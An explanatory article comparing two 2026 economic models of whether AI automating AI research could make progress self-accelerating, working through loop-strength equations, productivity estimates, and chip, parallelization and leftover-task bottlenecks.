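In 2026, two groups of economists built models that join several links of the AI economy into loops, then calibrated them by filling in the equations with measured or assumed numbers. Their conclusions seem to conflict, though the economist Basil Halperin worked on both papers. Cunningham and colleagues found in September that AI's contribution to AI research is probably still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Davidson and colleagues calculated that progress would accelerate if AI took over all software research and just 5 percent of the work elsewhere.

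### The condition for acceleration

Let A be training efficiency and Ȧ the amount that researchers add to it per year. Progress speeds up if the growth rate, Ȧ/A, rises with A. This happens only if a 1 percent rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1 percent.

Efficiency affects later discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Higher efficiency also gives a company more capable models (C), which add to its research effort (R), which produces more discoveries. Coupling strengths multiply along a chain, and separate routes add up, so the condition is

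$$\varepsilon_{C,A}\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}>1$$

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing by what remains on the right gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

This step assumes that the subtracted term is below 1, so that past discoveries don't cause acceleration on their own. The fraction is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if effort rises permanently by 1 percent. The other two factors are how strongly research effort responds to AI capability and how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

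Suppose the return to research is 1, and each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve. A company that has doubled its efficiency then needs twice the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If its better models multiply research effort by 2, the growth rate stays the same. It falls by a quarter if they multiply effort by 1.5, and rises by a quarter if they multiply it by 2.5.

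### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They base the response of capability to efficiency on the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as the same gain in compute. A model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling.

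They had almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

$$1\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times 6.5>1\quad\Rightarrow\quad\varepsilon_{R,C}>0.15$$

Reaching the threshold therefore requires one more ECI point to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach it if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

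For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.087$$

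or about 9 percent per point. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. To reach 1 over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

The two halves of this comparison don't quite match, because the fourfold estimate came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The result also depends heavily on the return to research. Newer estimates of efficiency growth are higher than threefold a year, and they lower the threshold considerably if research effort still triples.

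| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Loop strength with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9 percent | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent | 1.18 |

In the last row, the loop is already strong enough for acceleration. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort grew tenfold along with efficiency, the return would be 1 again. At a return of 0.5, roughly the figure from the contest to retrain GPT-2, the threshold would be 31 percent.

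A company's spending offers another way to estimate the middle factor. Earlier research on the trade-off between training and inference suggests that one ECI point is worth as much as running roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. The effect on total research effort also depends on S, the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, so the response is between 0.15 × S and 0.3 × S. At the upper value, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on inference to reach the threshold. At the lower value, even spending all of it would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share, but it was probably much lower until recently.

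### How much does AI help researchers?

The fourfold figure is an opinion, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers in many kinds of jobs estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Over 16 ECI points, that would be a gain of 2 to 4 percent per point and a loop strength between 0.14 and 0.28. But people may misjudge their own gains. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

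Counts of code are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Lines of code added per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) lists several reasons why the gain in research could be much smaller. AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. Engineers may also use it to write code that they would never have bothered to write themselves and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Some may simply enjoy producing code with AI.

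A gain in labour also produces a smaller gain in research effort, because research needs chips as well as people. The size of the difference is disputed. METR guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5, and suggests that a model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8. Anthropic's own statement implies about 40. If labour has a constant coupling strength, each of these figures determines how much a fourfold gain in labour would speed up research.

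| Labour gain needed to double progress | Coupling strength of labour | Effect of a fourfold labour gain | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 0.55 | × 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 5-fold | 0.43 | × 1.8 | 0.24 |
| 8-fold | 0.33 | × 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 40-fold | 0.19 | × 1.3 | 0.11 |

So even if the fourfold figure is right for labour, the software loop was probably well below 1 on average over those 16 points.

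AI companies have better evidence, but outsiders see little of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had earlier relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The evaluators had far more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

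METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic also had more chips and staff by then, so the doubling may not be due to better models alone. OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). A day of an agent's output may be worth less than a day of a researcher's, especially if the agent does work that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

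### Why an average may be out of date

Acceleration depends on the gain from the next ECI point, not on the average gain per point over the past two years. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them.

If the gain per point rose in a straight line from zero and averaged 8.7 percent, it would now be about 17 percent, slightly above the threshold. With a twofold productivity gain instead of a fourfold one, it would now be only 9 percent. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period than that it is too weak today.

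Recent measurements also point upwards. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Their policy paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic among its authors. The increase in AI's share doesn't translate directly into productivity, since AI may have taken over the easiest work first.

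Chan and colleagues write that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They base this on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, so their claim isn't independent support. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much research AI performs and how companies divide their computing power. If these reports included the share of research spending that goes to inference, outsiders could replace some of the guesses above with data.

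### What if AI took over part of every sector?

Davidson and colleagues included more loops and asked how much work AI would have to take over for growth to accelerate. In their condition, each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one part of the economy: producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (A).

$$f_Y+1\cdot f_S+5\cdot f_H+0.53\cdot f_A>1$$

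Tracing the effects of a 1 percent rise in AI labour makes the reasoning clear. AI labour is the total work that AI can do, which depends on the number of chips, the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software.

- In production, output rises by f_Y percent. If companies invest a constant share of output, the stock of chips eventually grows by the same percentage.
- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent. The return to research is 1, so software improves by f_S percent.
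- In chip research, the return is 5, so chips improve by 5 × f_H percent.
- In other research, better general technology raises output by 0.53 × f_A percent, which pays for more chips.

All four effects add to AI labour. If together they add more than 1 percent, each round is larger than the last.

The return of 5 for chips follows from historical data. Bloom and others showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that by 2014 it took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. Effort therefore grew at a continuous rate of about 6.7 percent a year and chip density at 34.7 percent:

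$$\frac{g_H}{g_R}=\frac{0.347}{0.067}\approx 5$$

Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, yet each 1 percent increase in research effort still produced about 5 percent more progress. Progress in the economy as a whole has responded much less to research. At a return of 0.53, research effort must grow almost twice as fast as general technology.

The table gives the total for several combinations.

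| Production | Software research | Chip research | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 percent | 100 percent | 0 | 5 percent | 1.08 |
| 5 percent | 100 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 1.33 |
| 13.3 percent | 13.3 percent | 13.3 percent | 13.3 percent | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 percent | 0 | 1.00 |

Fully automating software research only just reaches the border. Automating 5 percent of each of the other three areas as well adds 0.33, 0.25 of it from chip research. If AI takes over the same share of all four areas, slightly more than 13 percent is enough, because the four coefficients add up to 7.53. Davidson and colleagues simulated full software automation with 5 percent automation elsewhere and found that growth would reach a singularity, a point where the equations give infinite output, within six years.

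A threshold of 13 percent is harder to reach than it sounds, because AI would have to do that share of the work in factories, hospitals and chip laboratories as well as in software companies. In a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Returns to research in software and chips

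The return of 5 for chips is probably too high for this purpose. It covers all research spending, including equipment, whereas AI would at first replace only people. Forethought also starts with a return of about 5 for chip technology, then lowers it to 3, assuming that human labour makes up 60 percent of the inputs. With a return of 3, full software automation and 5 percent automation elsewhere give 1.23 instead of 1.33, and the threshold for all sectors rises from 13 to 18 percent. Forethought then doubles its estimate to about 6, because better chips also allow more capable models, and lowers it to about 4, because the easiest improvements get used up first. It lowers the estimate further, without giving a figure, because experts think the current kind of chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

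The exact return matters more for software because it is close to 1. Estimates vary widely by field. Forethought quotes 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for optimising plans and schedules) and 1.4 for training image-recognition networks. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

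Small differences in this number lead to very different outcomes. With a return of 1, automated software research keeps growth constant. With the average values Chan and colleagues use, which are equivalent to a return of about 1.4, efficiency would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. At a return of 0.8, full automation would give a temporary boost, and growth would then slow unless other loops made up the difference.

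These estimates could be too high or too low. Past researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the gains attributed to their effort may have come from extra chips, which would make the true return lower. But most studies leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better ways of using tools, and counting those would make it higher. Some studies also measure research effort by counting published authors, which is a poor guide to how many people work on AI inside private companies.

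### Why the two results can both be right

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much today's models add to research, while Davidson and colleagues calculated the effect of automation that has not happened yet. Software research could therefore be well below the threshold now and cross it when AI does most of the work.

The two calibrations also cover different loops. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the software loop, with the supply of chips held fixed. Their loop strength of 0.56 is roughly comparable to the software term in the other calibration's condition. If AI also did 7 percent of the work in production, chip research and other research, these terms would add 0.46 and bring the total to 1.02. With the lower loop strength of 0.24 implied by Redwood Research's guess, those shares would have to be about 12 percent to reach about the same total. A weak software loop therefore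 doesn't rule out acceleration in the wider economy.

The extra economic loops are much slower, however, because they depend on new chips and factories. Cunningham and colleagues left them out of their calibration partly for this reason and partly because including them would require estimates of five more coupling strengths. A total above 1 means that growth will eventually accelerate, but the acceleration may not be noticeable soon.

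### Experiments need chips

If researchers need a large experiment to test each idea, extra AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips will soon run out of things to do. Whitfill and Wu examined this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) by estimating how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour.

The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the best models. Suppose a company doubles its training efficiency but has the same number of chips. If a useful experiment means training a model of a fixed capability, it now takes half as much chip time, so the company can run twice as many. But if a useful experiment has to use 1 percent of the newest model's effective compute, experiments double in size along with the model. Each one then takes as much chip time as before, so the company can't run any more of them.

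In the second case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration in AI progress. They consider the question open because researchers can already predict much about large models from very small ones, and might get better at it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings of Whitfill and Wu inconclusive, but still list scarce computing power among the best arguments against acceleration.

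If chips for experiments were scarce, research effort would respond less to capability in the first calibration, and the software term would be smaller in the second. When AI does all the human work in software research, the software term is 1, but it falls to 0.5 if labour accounts for only half of the research effort and the rest is experiments on a fixed stock of chips. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, the total then falls to 0.83. Raising automation elsewhere to 8 percent would bring the total back above 1, mostly through better chips, so this bottleneck might delay acceleration for years without preventing it.

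Training compute can also be a limit if new methods work well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once efficiency has outgrown the available compute. They add, however, that AI researchers working with fixed compute might find methods suited to it.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

Both calibrations rely on returns to research measured in periods when research effort grew far more slowly than AI might allow. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, that output equals the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of people who now work at such companies.

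Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models wrongly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. Researchers also sometimes can't plan the next experiment until they have seen the last result. These constraints limit how many researchers a company can use productively at any time. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI who also co-wrote the September calibration, uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that raise this limit, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

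Growth after full automation depends on how fast that technology improves. If the limit rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual calculation still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate may rise once with automation and then stay constant. A software return above 1 is therefore necessary for acceleration but no longer sufficient.

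Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything earlier copies learned. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make automated researchers more varied than any human team, but today's are much less varied.

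Nobody has measured how much this limit matters. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as speeding up the training of GPT-2, and comparing what they achieve in a fixed time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that METR's agents gained less and less from extra spending on that task. The proposed experiment would have to separate duplicated effort from the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which METR's runs don't do.

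Growth is also limited by the time it takes to create each new generation of AI. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't reach a singularity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose AI capability doubles with each generation, and the generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. An endless series of doublings would then fit into two years. If no generation can take less than 3 months, the halving stops after 21 months, and capability then grows at a constant rate of 16-fold a year.

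Frontier training runs can now take 3 months or more, though companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from the start. The singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is therefore best read as a sign of very rapid growth, not as a forecast of when output becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such a result literally.

### Narrow gains and leftover tasks

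AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, because the software loop doesn't need broad ones. Customers might then see spectacular results in mathematics and programming but slow progress elsewhere.

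Even the narrow loop can weaken if AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. At first, each 1 percent gain in that step raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. After a tenfold improvement, the step accounts for only one eleventh of the remaining computation, and another 1 percent gain adds just 0.09 percent. The growth spurt therefore ends unless AI learns to improve the other step as well. Cunningham and colleagues reply that narrow progress could spill over, for example if an AI system trying to improve a benchmark score discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

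In Davidson and colleagues' condition, purely narrow progress means fully automating software research and nothing else. The total is then exactly at the threshold of 1, so whether growth accelerates depends on whether the true return to software research is slightly above or below its assumed value. A little automation of chip research matters so much to their result because it moves the total away from this threshold.

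Tasks that people still do create a similar problem within each sector. If AI does 90 percent of the work on a project and people do the other 10 percent, even infinitely fast AI can make the project only ten times as fast. Extra AI labour has less effect long before the project reaches that limit. Once AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, its part takes up 47 percent of the remaining time, so 1 percent more AI labour speeds up the project by about 0.47 percent, down from 0.9 percent at the original speed. At 100 times the original speed, the figure is only 0.08 percent.

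Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. In the last example, if AI took over another 9 percent of the tasks and left people with 1 percent, the strength would rise from 0.08 to about 0.5. Their reply is mathematically sound, but the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on what those tasks are or how much they would slow research.

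### Users in the two models

Neither model includes a network effect among users, in which people join a service or pay more for it because others use it. In both, users matter because they add to output or revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop in which economic growth generates data that improves models, but they do not quantify it.

A network effect could be added to their economic loops by making output respond more strongly to capability. For one company, that response would include customers won from competitors. For the whole industry, only new use would count, so a network effect that moved users from Gemini to ChatGPT would do little to bring the total closer to 1.
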